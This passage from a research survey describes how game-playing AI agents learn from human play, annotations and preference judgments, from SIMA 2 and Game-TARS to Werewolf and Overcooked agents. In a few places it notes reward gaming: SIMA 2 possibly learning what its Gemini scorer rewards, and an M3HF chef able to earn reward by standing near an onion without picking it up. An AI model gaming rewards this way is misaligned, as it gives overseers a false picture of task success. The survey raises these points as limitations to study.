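SIMA 2 also improved through its own play in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not trained on. Gemini scored each attempt, and training on those attempts raised the agent's scores on a fixed set of tasks above the success threshold. The SIMA Team had checked Gemini's scoring against a small set of human preferences. But Gemini's scores were used for both training and the reported results, so the agent may have improved its scores partly by learning what Gemini rewards.

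ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent trained on far more human play than Lumine was, with over 20,000 hours in pre-training and about 2,000 afterwards. Many of the players said what they were thinking at least three times a minute as they played. Software transcribed their speech, and a language model cleaned up the transcripts. These recordings supplied 127 billion of the 233 billion tokens of game data.

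Some players stopped playing while they talked, so their spoken thoughts weren't paired with any action. The developers therefore had the model write new thoughts for difficult moments in the human recordings, and kept only those that led it to predict the player's next action correctly.

Timing errors caused a less obvious problem. If the log records an action late, the matching image already shows its effect, and the model learns to infer actions from their results. OpenAI's labelling model was supposed to do that, but an agent in a live game has to act before it can see the result. The Game-TARS team corrected the timing by matching logged mouse movements to the cursor on the screen. Lumine's developers had to realign recordings in which the logged actions and the video were up to two seconds apart.

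Players also repeat their previous action in more than 90% of recorded steps, so a model can predict most actions by copying the last one. *Game-TARS* halves an action's weight in the cloning loss with each repeat. If a player holds W for five steps, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. They add up to about 1.94 instead of 5, so the steps where the player changes action count for more of the loss.

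During Game-TARS's training, the developers also reassigned keys at random and listed the new controls in the prompt. This teaches the model to follow the stated controls instead of memorized ones. The same training might have helped Lumine in Honkai: Star Rail. Game-TARS achieved about twice the success rate of the previous best agent on Minecraft tasks and performed nearly as well as new human players in unfamiliar browser games.

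### The market for gameplay recordings

Gameplay recordings now attract large investments. General Intuition raised $220 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $6.2 billion, for a total of more than $650 million in funding (Takahashi, 2026, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models*). Its recordings come from a sister company, Medal, where players upload clips of their games. Chief executive Pim de Witte said that Medal was on track for three billion uploads a year and that General Intuition trains its models on billions of videos labelled with actions. With these labels, the company would not need to infer which keys players pressed.

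De Witte also said the many accidents in the clips provide examples of rare events. But players choose which clips to share, so striking moments are probably more common in the collection than in ordinary play. Short clips are also less suited to teaching an agent to finish a mission lasting several hours.

Worldmodeldata, a start-up in Cambridge, England, raised £7 million in July 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Worldmodeldata raises £7M to train AI on video games* that the company licenses footage and engine data instead of taking videos from the web. It combines the video, the player's inputs and the positions of objects in the game into datasets for world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. It had not yet signed any customers.

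Permission can come from both publishers and players. A publisher can license a game's images and engine data, but the inputs come from the players. The SIMA Team obtained both kinds of permission, using commercial games under licences for this purpose and paying players who had given informed consent. Tan and colleagues paid their players and told them that the recordings would be used only for research on AI agents. For the publishers' side, they relied on following the games' terms of service. Unlike these hired players, Medal's users upload clips to share them, which does not by itself amount to agreeing that a company may train a commercial model on them.

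### From a virtual kitchen to a real robot

Investors in these companies are betting partly on robotics, where recording demonstrations is slow and expensive. In *From Gameplay to Policy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether play could replace some of those demonstrations. They built a virtual-reality cooking game in which people use their bare hands to follow recipes, and collected ten hours of play. The game records the position of each hand and checks whether the player has completed each step, so nobody has to label the data.

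A robot cannot copy these movements directly, because its gripper works differently from a human hand. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict from an image where to grasp an object and how the hand should move from there. They gave these predictions to a robot policy as extra inputs, then trained both on a few demonstrations of each task. As a control, they trained the same combined system without the game data.

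| Test | Demonstrations per task | Demonstrations only | Control without game data | With game data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| Simulation | 50 | 76.5% | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| Real robot | 10 | 30 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 41 of 60 |

Game data raised the success rate in simulation by 10.0 percentage points with five demonstrations, but by only 4.3 points with 50. On the real robot, a humanoid with a two-fingered gripper, the gain was 18.3 points across picking up objects, pouring and using tools. The controls did no better than policies trained on demonstrations alone, so the improvement came from the game data, not the larger network.

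The size of the gain on the real robot is very uncertain. With 60 trials per method, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 36 points. The experiment also doesn't show that the recipes and rewards mattered, because nobody trained the same network on ten hours of ordinary hand movements recorded in virtual reality.

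## Human judgments of play, for one agent and for several

Game records include behavior that nobody would want an agent to copy. Developers can also ask people which play they approve of and train an agent to produce more of it. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people could give, so developers usually fit a reward model to these judgments and train the agent on the model's scores.

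### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a judge watches two pieces of play, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model scores every step of each piece, and R(A) and R(B) are the totals. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these totals into a probability:

P(judge prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = σ(R(A) − R(B))

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the KTO loss in the Werewolf section. If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, and a lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.15.

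The reward model's loss has the same form as the cloning loss, with the judge's choice in place of the player's action. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. A tie can count as half a vote for each side, as in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that preferences reveal rewards only through differences in the totals. Totals of 102 and 101 therefore give the same 73% chance of preferring the higher total as totals of 2 and 1. Comparisons also don't show which step earned the reward, since three steps worth 0, 0 and 2 add up to the same total as three steps worth 1, 1 and 0.

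### Marking progress in a 3D playroom

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained an agent at DeepMind to follow spoken-style requests in a simulated house full of toys and furniture. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, responds. A scoring rule for a request such as "set a cup down near you" would be hard to write, since people can phrase the request in many ways and may disagree about what counts as near. But a person watching can usually tell at once whether the solver has done it.

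The team first trained an agent to imitate the solvers in games between two people. People then played as setters with this agent in five-minute episodes. Episodes are hard to compare because the rooms, requests and conversations all differ, so the team asked raters to watch one episode at a time and mark the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. For example, if the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom each deserved a positive mark, while picking up something else deserved a negative one.

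These marks become comparisons between two moments in the same episode. For example, a rater might give positive marks when the solver picks up the duck at 10 seconds and enters the bedroom at 20 seconds, then a negative mark when it drops the duck at 30 seconds.

| Moments compared | Marks between them | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s and 15 s | One positive | The later moment is better |
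| 5 s and 25 s | Two positive | The later moment is better |
| 25 s and 35 s | One negative | The earlier moment is better |
| 11 s and 19 s | None | The two are about equally good |
| 15 s and 35 s | One positive, one negative | Nothing, because training skips the pair |

The reward model estimates a utility U from everything seen and said up to a given moment. For the pair at 5 and 15 seconds, training reduces −log σ(U(15) − U(5)), the Bradley–Terry loss applied to two moments instead of two games. The agent's reward at each step is the change in U. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the starting utility, so dropping the duck and picking it up again earns nothing extra unless U ends up higher. In preliminary experiments, a model trained to predict the marks directly produced a weaker agent.

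Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes total roughly 30,000 hours of play. Some episodes showed two people, and in others a second person took control whenever the agent failed and then handed control back. The team also created artificial mistakes by swapping instructions or replies between episodes.

During reinforcement learning, the software recreated a recorded episode's starting position and replayed the setter's behaviour while the agent acted freely. The agent also kept training on the human games, which limited how far it could depart from human behaviour. Because a replayed setter cannot answer questions, the agent learned little about conversation this way. The team also tried a cloned setter, a human proxy that could respond. Agents trained with it did as well with real people as agents trained with replayed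 setters, but worse on recorded scenarios chosen to be difficult.

In live tests, people judged the feedback-trained agent successful in 89% of interactions, significantly more often than the clone. Abramson and colleagues report this as 92% or 93% of the human success rate, which implies a human rate of about 96%. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, the agent succeeded about twice as often as the clone, which had stopped improving with further imitation.

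On 162 difficult scenarios that people scored, the feedback-trained agent, with 71 million parameters, beat even a larger clone with 165 million. Another agent, trained with hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly on the requests people actually made.

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the raters have seen, so developers need new judgments as the agent changes. Abramson and colleagues tested this with requests to build a tower. They collected and marked 55,000 episodes with the clone, trained a new agent, then did the same with 66,000 episodes from that agent. Each round improved the results, and the second agent scored higher than people did on this task. The experiment covers only one kind of request, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from marking the new agent's mistakes and how much from having more than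 twice as much data.

Feedback helped less with answering questions than with moving and handling objects. Abramson and colleagues also warn that raters tend to judge what they can see at the moment. If raters often mark a step as a mistake, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the setter's goal.

### Choosing among behaviours people had shown

A clone trained on many players learns several ways of doing the same thing, and a game designer may want only one of them. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, studied this in Bleeding Edge, an online game for two teams of four. Players start on a small island and run to one of three jump pads, which launch them to different parts of the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always used one chosen pad. The run takes about ten seconds, and an agent pressing random buttons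 never reached a pad.

The training followed the usual sequence for chatbots. The team first trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play, recorded with the consent players gave when they accepted the game's licence. The network took only the screen as input and chose controller inputs. It reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 test runs. The team then fine-tuned it on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, and the rate rose to 89%. A network trained on those 300 runs alone failed about twice as often. It also kept running into the wall if it missed a pad, whereas the agent with broad training sometimes turned around and tried again.

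Next, the fine-tuned agent played 2,400 runs, and software rather than people compared them in pairs. It ranked runs that reached the chosen pad highest, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none, and it broke ties in favour of the faster run. Jelley and colleagues used these synthetic preferences so they could vary the number of comparisons without worrying about inconsistent judges.

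About 100 comparisons were enough for a reward model to predict more than 90% of the preferences among unseen runs. The team estimates that a person could label that many in under an hour. The comparisons may have required only about 15 recorded runs, because the software compared every pair in a set, and 15 runs give 105 pairs. Real judges would sometimes contradict themselves or disagree with each other, so they would probably need to label more.

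Here 100 comparisons were enough, while DeepMind collected five million marks, probably mainly because the reward model in Bleeding Edge only had to recognise one outcome on one small part of a map. DeepMind's had to judge whatever people asked for. A designer who wanted a particular jump pad could also have written the rule down, as the researchers did. Preferences would be more useful for qualities such as style, which this experiment did not test.

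Reward models that used the agent's internal representation of the screen were more accurate than models that used random projections of the image, at every number of comparisons. Jelley and colleagues also added a step called preference fine-tuning, in which the reward model scored the training runs and the agent was trained to imitate the best 20% before reinforcement learning began. This step made reinforcement learning faster with every reward model they tried. The speedup mattered because the game runs in real time, and 9,600 training episodes took about a day.

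Without preference fine-tuning, the agent learned through reinforcement learning to reach the left pad consistently, but after a day it reached the right pad only about 40% of the time. Although the two tasks look equally hard, only 1% of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the right pad began at one of the two right-hand starting points, so in half of the episodes the agent almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded. With preference fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, it learned to use the right pad in the same time.

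The balanced set of 300 runs had improved reliability but narrowed the agent's behaviour. When Jelley and colleagues skipped that set and trained the broad clone directly, it learned left and right more evenly, though its final success rate was lower. This gives developers who plan to use preferences a reason to keep some variety in the earlier stages, even if the agent then makes more mistakes.

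### Whose action earned the judgment?

Only one agent was learning in each of these studies. When several agents are learning, a judgment of the team's play doesn't show which agent's actions led to it. Suppose a judge compares two videos of a pair of cooks in Overcooked, the shared-kitchen game from the Hanabi section, and the reward model scores the first video one point higher. The first cook may have played one point better in that video, the second cook may have, or the first may have played three points better while the second played two points worse. Under all three explanations, the probability that the judge prefers the first video is 73%. If training rewards both cooks for the preferred video, it may reinforce the second cook's mistakes.

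Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) outlines several standard solutions. One gives each agent a "difference reward" equal to its marginal contribution to the team's result. If two cooks deliver five soups and the first would have delivered five alone, the second cook's difference reward is zero. Another solution compares an agent's action with a baseline for what it might have done instead. A third divides the estimated value of the team's situation among the agents. The first two require knowing what would have happened otherwise. A simulator can often provide this information, but an archive of finished games records only what happened.

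### Why records of good play are not enough

Separate judgments for each player would make clear whose action the judge liked, but the records could still lack essential information. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what a fixed set of comparisons must contain for an algorithm to find an equilibrium. They assume that each player has their own reward and says which of two recorded games they prefer, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

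The difficulty is easiest to see in two small games with invented payoffs. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| What the players do | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the recorded play | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 alone deviates | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player 2 alone deviates | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Both deviate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A player who deviates alone drops from 2 to 1 in game 1 but rises from 2 to 3 in game 2, so the recorded play is an equilibrium only in game 1. If the archive contains only the first row, the two games look identical. Collecting more such records doesn't help, and neither does comparing one recorded game with another, since both are worth 2 to each player and the preference would be random.

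The archive must include games in which one player deviates and the other does not. Player 1 would prefer the recorded play to their own deviation 73% of the time in game 1 but only 27% in game 2, so a few dozen labels would be enough to tell the games apart. The last row is unnecessary because an equilibrium depends only on what a player can gain by deviating alone.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the game, data with "unilateral coverage" is enough to find an approximate equilibrium. Such data covers an equilibrium and every case in which one player deviates from it. This can require much less data than covering every combination of actions. In a one-turn game with seven players and ten actions each, there are ten million combinations, but an equilibrium and its single-player deviations make up only 64.

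They also prove, using a pair of zero-sum games, that recording the equilibrium alone is not enough. The archive contains two outcomes, the equilibrium of each game, and both are worth 0.5. Whatever pair of policies an algorithm chooses, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to 1 across the two games, so in at least one game they could gain 0.5 or more between them, on a scale where the largest payoff is 1.

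If a single agent's records include the best way to play, it can treat every unrecorded action as bad without playing any worse. In a game with other players, it matters whether an unrecorded action is really bad, because another player may try it.

A developer who doesn't yet know the equilibrium cannot list the deviations from it. Archives of ordinary human games may contain some of them, in games where one player makes a mistake or tries something odd while the others play well. Keeping only expert games would remove many of these records.

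### A test with simulated judges

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in Overcooked and three simpler games. Their "experts" were fully trained agents, and the weaker players were agents whose training stopped early. Software simulated the judges by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the game scores, so no human preferences were involved. Each of the four Overcooked datasets contained 960 recorded games, with a different mix of these agents.

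| Both experts | One expert, one weaker player | Both weaker players | Both random | Score in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | – | – | 3.4 |
| 75% | – | – | 25% | 35.3 |
| 50% | 25% | – | 25% | 221.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 238.9 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. Changing a quarter of the data from games between two experts to games with one expert and one weaker player raised the average score from 35 to 222, and the dataset with the least expert play had the highest average score.

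These results fit the theory but don't test it very directly. The two cooks share a reward, so neither has a reason to betray the other as in game 2 above. The expert-only dataset probably also failed for a simpler reason. When all the games are about equally good, a reward model can learn little about good play from comparing them, and Zhang and colleagues found in one of the other games that a reward model trained only on expert play gave almost no useful signal. The main comparison also lacks an agent trained only to imitate the expert games, which would have shown how much the agents lost by relying on learned rewards.

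Variety did not always help. In Spread, where agents must cover several landmarks, all four mixtures gave about the same score. In Reference, where each agent knows only the other's target, expert-only data did badly and the other three mixtures did equally well. In Tag, a chase that needs precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

The team made two changes to the training. One was a penalty for sudden jumps in reward between neighbouring steps. A comparison reveals only the total reward, so a reward model can put the whole total on a single step, which makes reinforcement learning harder. Four steps worth 0, 0, 0 and 2 have the same total as four steps worth 0.5 each, but the squared differences between neighbouring steps add up to 4 instead of zero. The penalty improved the scores in Spread and Reference, made almost no difference in Overcooked and slightly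 lowered the score in Tag.

The other change had a much larger effect. The team trained a model to imitate the recorded play and penalised the new agents for choosing actions to which that model gave a low probability, much as anchor policies were used in Diplomacy and Hanabi. In Overcooked, agents trained on the most varied data scored 0 without this penalty and 239 with it, so the learned rewards were useful here only when something kept the agents close to the data.

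*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this line of theory to datasets with corrupted entries. Its analysis starts from the assumption that the data cover all the relevant variation in both the rewards and the way the game responds to actions, which is a stronger assumption than unilateral coverage.

### Splitting one preference among a team

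If judges give only one verdict for the whole team, an algorithm has to divide the credit itself. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, do this without training a separate reward model. They rearrange the relation that trained Metamon's critic in the Pokémon section:

reward now = Q(situation, joint action) − γ · V(next situation)

Q is the long-term value of what the team does now, V is the value of the next situation, averaged over chance outcomes, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. When the right-hand side replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the algorithm can learn the values directly from the preferences. This removes the separate second stage in which a reward model's errors could distort the policy.

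The algorithm assumes that the team's value, Q, is a weighted sum of one value per agent, and it learns the weights in that sum. Each agent then clones its own recorded actions under an exponential rule like Metamon's, but using the advantage of the team's joint action. At any moment, every member of the team therefore gets the same cloning weight, including a member who made a mistake. Individual credit emerges over many records because Q is a sum, so the exponential splits into one factor per agent. An agent's good action raises the cloning weight whatever its teammates do, while their contributions average out. This works only if the records show the action alongside different choices by the teammates, so varied data is again important.

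Bui and colleagues tested the method on small battles in StarCraft II, in which each unit is a separate agent. For each of the 19 scenarios, they took 2,000 pairs of battles recorded from agents of different skill. They made one set of labels by marking the battle from the more skilled agents as better. For the other set, GPT-4o read details such as the units' remaining health and chose the better battle. The table shows the average win rate across the scenarios.

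| Method | Skill-based labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns separately from the team's label | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Reward model first, then reinforcement learning | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Clone of the preferred battles | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Team value as a plain sum | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL, with learned weights | 35.1% | 38.5% |

In this test, agents that learned separately from team labels, ignoring their teammates, did worse than plain clones. Splitting the value among the agents gave most of the improvement. Learning the weights instead of using a plain sum added only about three percentage points. O-MAPL also did best on three tasks in which separate agents control parts of one simulated robot, by 25% on one task and about 2% on the other two.

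Every method did better with GPT-4o's labels. One likely reason is that the skill-based rule does not account for what happened in a particular battle, so it ranks a skilled group's worst game above a weaker group's best. Human labels might be better still, or less consistent. Bui and colleagues could not test this because they found no human-labelled preference datasets for training several agents together. They also note that their method needs many comparisons, which would be a larger problem if people had to make them.

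### Feedback in words

A person can also say which agent should do what. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pauses training at most five times so that a person can watch a video of the agents and comment on it. GPT-4o then sorts the comments by agent and uses a set of templates to turn them into extra rewards. If the person says that the red chef should be responsible for the onion, the red chef gets a penalty equal to its distance from the onion in squares.

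The person has thus done the credit assignment that the algorithm must do when it learns from comparisons. But the chef could earn the extra reward without doing what the person intended, by standing beside the onion and not picking it up. The system therefore gives the newest reward more weight if the original game score rises after the next phase of training, and less weight otherwise. It also reduces the weight of older advice over time. This safeguard requires a game that already has a score, so the method speeds up learning towards a known goal but could not teach a style of play that the score doesn't measure.

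The main test was a version of Overcooked in which three chefs make salads. Each chef sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and the large reward comes only when the team delivers the right salad. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, using the hardest recipe and a kitchen with a partition that forces the chefs to pass things across.

| Version | Average score |
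|---|---|
| Comments once, at the start of training | 43.1 |
| Comments turned into rewards without sorting them by agent or using templates | 45.3 |
| Sorting and templates, but no adjustment of weights | 68.7 |
| Full method | 102.7 |

Repeated comments helped far more than comments at the start alone. Early on, a person can only guess what will go wrong, whereas later videos show the actual mistakes. In a separate comparison on the same task, the full method scored 164.8 after 400 rounds of training. This differs from the score in the table, presumably because it comes from one point in training while the table averages over more of it. IPPO, the algorithm the method builds on, had reached only 27.4 after 1,000 rounds. Another algorithm, with hand-written rewards added for useful actions such as chopping, reached 94.9 at best. These results come from three training runs per method.

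People gave the main feedback, but Wang and colleagues used simulated bad advice to test the "mixed quality" in the paper's title. In one test, the system received comments saying that the chefs had finished the task and had nothing to improve, when they had coordinated badly. The resulting agents did slightly worse than agents trained with no comments. Such useless praise is a milder test than confident advice to do the wrong thing would be. Wang and colleagues also prove that bad advice can cause only a limited loss, assuming that training converges and that the system measures each change in score accurately.

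Comments from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2024, brought little benefit. From the same videos, it generated vague suggestions such as improving coordination, while a person pointed out that the chefs had picked the wrong vegetable. Newer models may produce more specific comments. The method also worked in a five-a-side football game, where people watched a one-minute clip and gave advice such as running into space. In that game, the method outperformed the standard algorithms on most measures, including win rate.

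### Ratings that only test the agents

When researchers ask people to judge AI teammates, they often do so only after training has finished. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three AI partners and ranked them. Of these people, 48 ranked the new agent first, and it also had the highest average score with people, 476 compared with 370 and 356 for the others.

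Human ratings and game scores do not always agree. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports an experiment in which 241 people played Hanabi with several kinds of agent and rated the teamwork. Agents based on Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest ratings, which fits their good results with the human proxies in the Hanabi challenge. But agents that scored well with a range of other agents were not necessarily the ones people preferred. A reward model trained on such ratings could therefore teach an agent something the game score leaves out. The study used the ratings to evaluate agents that had already finished training.

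## What human data adds and what it costs

The agents in the previous sections learned from human data ranging from a few hundred annotated games to tens of thousands of hours of video. Most also learned from self-play, a stronger program or a designed reward, so a good final result does not by itself show what the human data contributed.

| Case | Human data | Labels added | Other training signal | Result with people | Does an experiment isolate the human data? |
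|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy (Cicero) | 125,261 games, 12.9 million messages | Intended moves, inferred by a model | Self-play without messages | 25.8% average score, where an equal share is 14.3% | Only in the no-press game, where anchored self-play scored about twice as much as unanchored |
| Werewolf (Thinker) | About 18,800 sessions | Summaries of speeches, written by a model | Self-play | 45–47% of games won, against 40.5% for people | No |
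| Werewolf (MaKTO) | 331 games | Experts' written reasons | New games, labelled mostly by fixed rules | 12 wins in 20 games against skilled teams | No, every version started from the clone |
| Pokémon (SyntheticRL-V2) | About 475,000 battles | Guessed teams and missing actions | Games between agents | 64–80% estimated chance of beating a random opponent | No |
| Hanabi (best response to a clone) | 1,858 two-player games | None | Reinforcement learning with the clone as partner | No test with people, 19.4 points with human proxies | Nearly, since plain self-play with the same settings scored 10.2 |
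| Go (LoGos) | Over 5 million games, 100,000 comments | A Go program's analysis | Rewards from the same program | No games against people | No |
| Minecraft (VPT) | About 70,000 hours of video | Inferred key presses | Rewards for items | Diamonds in almost 20% of games, against 15% for people | Nearly, since a random start earned almost no reward |
| Genshin Impact (Lumine) | 2,424 hours | Instructions and written thoughts | None | First act in 56 minutes, against 53 for experts | Partly, by training stage |
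| 3D playroom | Games between people, plus 364,690 judged episodes | 5.1 million marks | Reward model built from the marks | 89% success, against about 96% for people | For the marks, yes |

Human data made the largest measured difference in Diplomacy and Hanabi, where the agent had to fit in with other players' habits, and in Minecraft and the playroom, where it needed people to lead it to a reward or decide what deserved one. Nobody has measured its effect as directly for the Werewolf, Pokémon or Go agents, although they learned from some of the largest collections of human data.

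A small dataset can be valuable, depending on how developers use it. The 1,858 Hanabi games were far more useful for building a practice partner than for training an agent to copy their moves. Imitation alone was rarely enough, and Lumine is the only agent in the table that reached its best result without another training signal.

### Four costs

Developers pay for human play, annotations of the games, judgments of an agent's new play, and tests of the finished agent. They can reuse the games and annotations for many agents, but each new agent needs new tests and often new judgments.

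Collecting games costs little where players already save them, as on Pokémon Showdown, but developers then have to repair the records. Lumine's developers had to pay 70 people to play. Hired players also vary a lot. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) collected 709 games from 32 people, including master's and doctoral students, for *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*. The researchers warn that some participants get distracted and play almost at random, while others learn something other than what the game is meant to teach.

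Annotation needs people with more skill. The Werewolf experts spent more than 1,000 hours on fewer than 400 games. Software can do much of this work if it can produce the labels reliably, as it could for the Minecraft videos and the Go positions.

Having people judge new play can take more work than either. The playroom raters had to mark about 30,000 hours of episodes. Judging play by fixed rules takes far less work, but the agent also learns any errors in the rules, as MaKTO's Witch did.

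The cost of testing depends on how many people each game needs. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) recruited 160 people at $10 an hour to play 800 seven-player games, some with six copies of the agent and others mostly with people. The participants made a total of 4,000 individual appearances in these games. If a game took half an hour, the wages came to about $20,000. Each overall win rate is still based on only 200 games, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 10 percentage points between two players of equal strength.

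### Werewolf without human games

Xu and colleagues avoided human records because they are expensive and hard to collect. Their agent starts from a general language model, which can discuss the game but chooses its actions badly. They demonstrated the problem by having GPT-4 play rock-paper-scissors 100 times. Each time, it correctly explained that a player should choose each shape with equal probability, but over the 100 games it played rock far too often.

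The same thing happened in Werewolf. On the first night, the werewolves know nothing about the other players' roles, so they should pick a victim at random. The language model favoured player 0, which would let a Doctor (who protects one player each night) guess the victim.

The solution was to let the language model propose actions and train a separate, much smaller network to choose between them. At each turn, the language model sorts earlier statements into likely truths and likely lies, guesses everybody's role, and then suggests three actions that follow different strategies.

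This network first learned to imitate language-model play, with no human games, and then trained by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps. In each game, the current version filled four of the seven seats. Older versions filled the other three, or language models prompted to play in a certain style, such as a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser. These styles gave the agent some of the variety that human opponents would have provided. Winning earned 100 points, with small extra rewards for useful actions such as voting for a werewolf.

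The trained network corrected several of the language model's recurring mistakes. For example, when two players claimed to be the Seer, the language model abstained 69% of the time, even though one of them had to be a werewolf. The trained agent abstained much less often. The network also improved language models it had not trained with, raising GPT-4's average win rate as a villager from 23% to 35%.

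In the main human test, one player joined six people.

| Player joining six people | Wins as villager | Wins as werewolf | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 29% | 54% | 42% |
| Trained agent | 36% | 67% | 52% |
| Another person | 38% | 66% | 52% |

The agent therefore did as well as a human player without learning from any human games. The participants also knew which player was the AI, which may have made them suspicious of it. But they only had to be adults fluent in English, whereas MaKTO faced very experienced players. One player also has limited influence on the result, as in the Thinker's test.

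The small network can choose only from what the language model suggests. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, removed this limit by training the language model too. Their method, latent space policy optimization (LSPO), repeats three steps:

1. An 8-billion-parameter model plays 1,000 games and suggests three different things to say at each turn. Software groups similar statements, so that the Werewolf's many possible speeches become three strategies at first and one more in each later round.
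2. An algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization learns when to use each strategy. An action's regret is the extra reward that a player would have earned by choosing it instead of following the current policy. Suppose the total regrets are 3 for accusing somebody, 1 for staying quiet and −2 for claiming to be the Seer. The next policy accuses 75% of the time, stays quiet 25% of the time and never makes the claim.
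3. The regrets determine which of the three suggested statements the language model should prefer, and it trains on those preferences. It then plays new games, which may contain new strategies.

In the first round, one group of werewolf statements consisted of accidental confessions. These confessions later disappeared, and the werewolves began inventing Seer results and defending each other.

Xu and colleagues tested every version of LSPO against the final one. Over three rounds, the win rate rose from 54% to 73% as werewolves and from 18% to 27% as villagers. The agent from the 2024 paper won 47% overall against the same opponent. LSPO's 50% comes from playing itself, which guarantees that result, and the 3-point gap is well within the margin of error. LSPO has never played with people. Tests against related agents can also be misleading, as they were for MaKTO's self-play version.

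### Rewards in place of records

These Werewolf agents replaced human games partly with rules about good play. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea more directly in a 2026 study of six social deduction games. Training that rewarded only wins was unstable in Werewolf, where the average reward fell by more than half from its peak. In Avalon, the average reward rose only from about 0.23 to 0.39.

The researchers then rewarded a model for working out hidden roles. The game software stores every player's role, so it can check each guess without human labels. In Avalon, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at identifying each player's team rose from about 55% to 78%. Its score for finding the werewolves in Werewolf rose from about 0.46 to 0.65, with the largest gains on later days of the game, when it had more votes and accusations to interpret.

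When Zhang and colleagues trained four Avalon roles separately on wins alone, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. The Assassin can win at the end of the game by identifying Merlin, a member of the opposing team, so its result depends largely on one guess. The other roles' results also depend on what many players say and do, which is why the reward for winning often failed.

For full games, they combined several rewards:

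R = λ₁·reading + λ₂·influence + λ₃·events − λ₄·format errors − λ₅·leaks

Reading measures how well the agent identifies hidden roles, and influence measures whether other players then act as it intended. Events include voting out a werewolf, and leaks are illegal disclosures of secret information. The λs weight each part, and the agent receives no direct reward for winning.

The trained model controlled all the players on the villagers' side in nine-player Werewolf. Its win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95% during training. It then played 100 games against each of nine other language models and won between 72% and 96% of them, depending on the opponent.

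An agent needs to work out the other players' hidden roles as well as influence them, because persuading them is harmful if it suspects the wrong player. In an earlier test, Zhang and colleagues changed only the prompts, with no training. Asking one small model to plan its influence lowered its win rate from 21% to 12%, but asking it to track hidden roles as well raised the rate to 34%.

The high win rates may depend heavily on the agents' habit of voting together. Against the nine opponents, the reading score was only 0.52 to 0.64, below the 0.67 that an agent gets by naming three suspects and finding two of the three werewolves. Many of the players who followed the agent's lead were probably copies of itself, so the villagers could have learned from the influence reward a convention among themselves that human players might not follow.

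The study included no games with people, but it collected blinded ratings of complete games on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52 after training. The rating for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which could be chance (p = 0.067). Zhang and colleagues describe all the raters as invited people, but they also mention an overlap between the "evaluator model family" and one of the opponents, so a language model may have supplied many of the ratings.

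Specific rewards can replace human records for skills that the software can check. They are less suited to teaching an agent how people will respond, because the responses in training come from language models. Nobody has tested agents trained with these rewards against MaKTO under the same rules, so it is unknown which approach produces the stronger player.

### Learning during play with fewer human moves

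An agent could also use less human data by continuing to learn while it plays. *Multi-Agent Language Models* tested this in ten text adventures, in which the game describes a place and the player types a command such as "northeast". GPT-2, a small language model, first learned from about 217,000 human moves in similar games. It then suggested commands, and a reinforcement learning agent chose one.

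In the original system, GPT-2 stayed fixed after this preparation. The new version also trained it on moves from the game in progress. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Human moves used | GPT-2 fixed during play | GPT-2 updated during play |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.1% | 24.0% |
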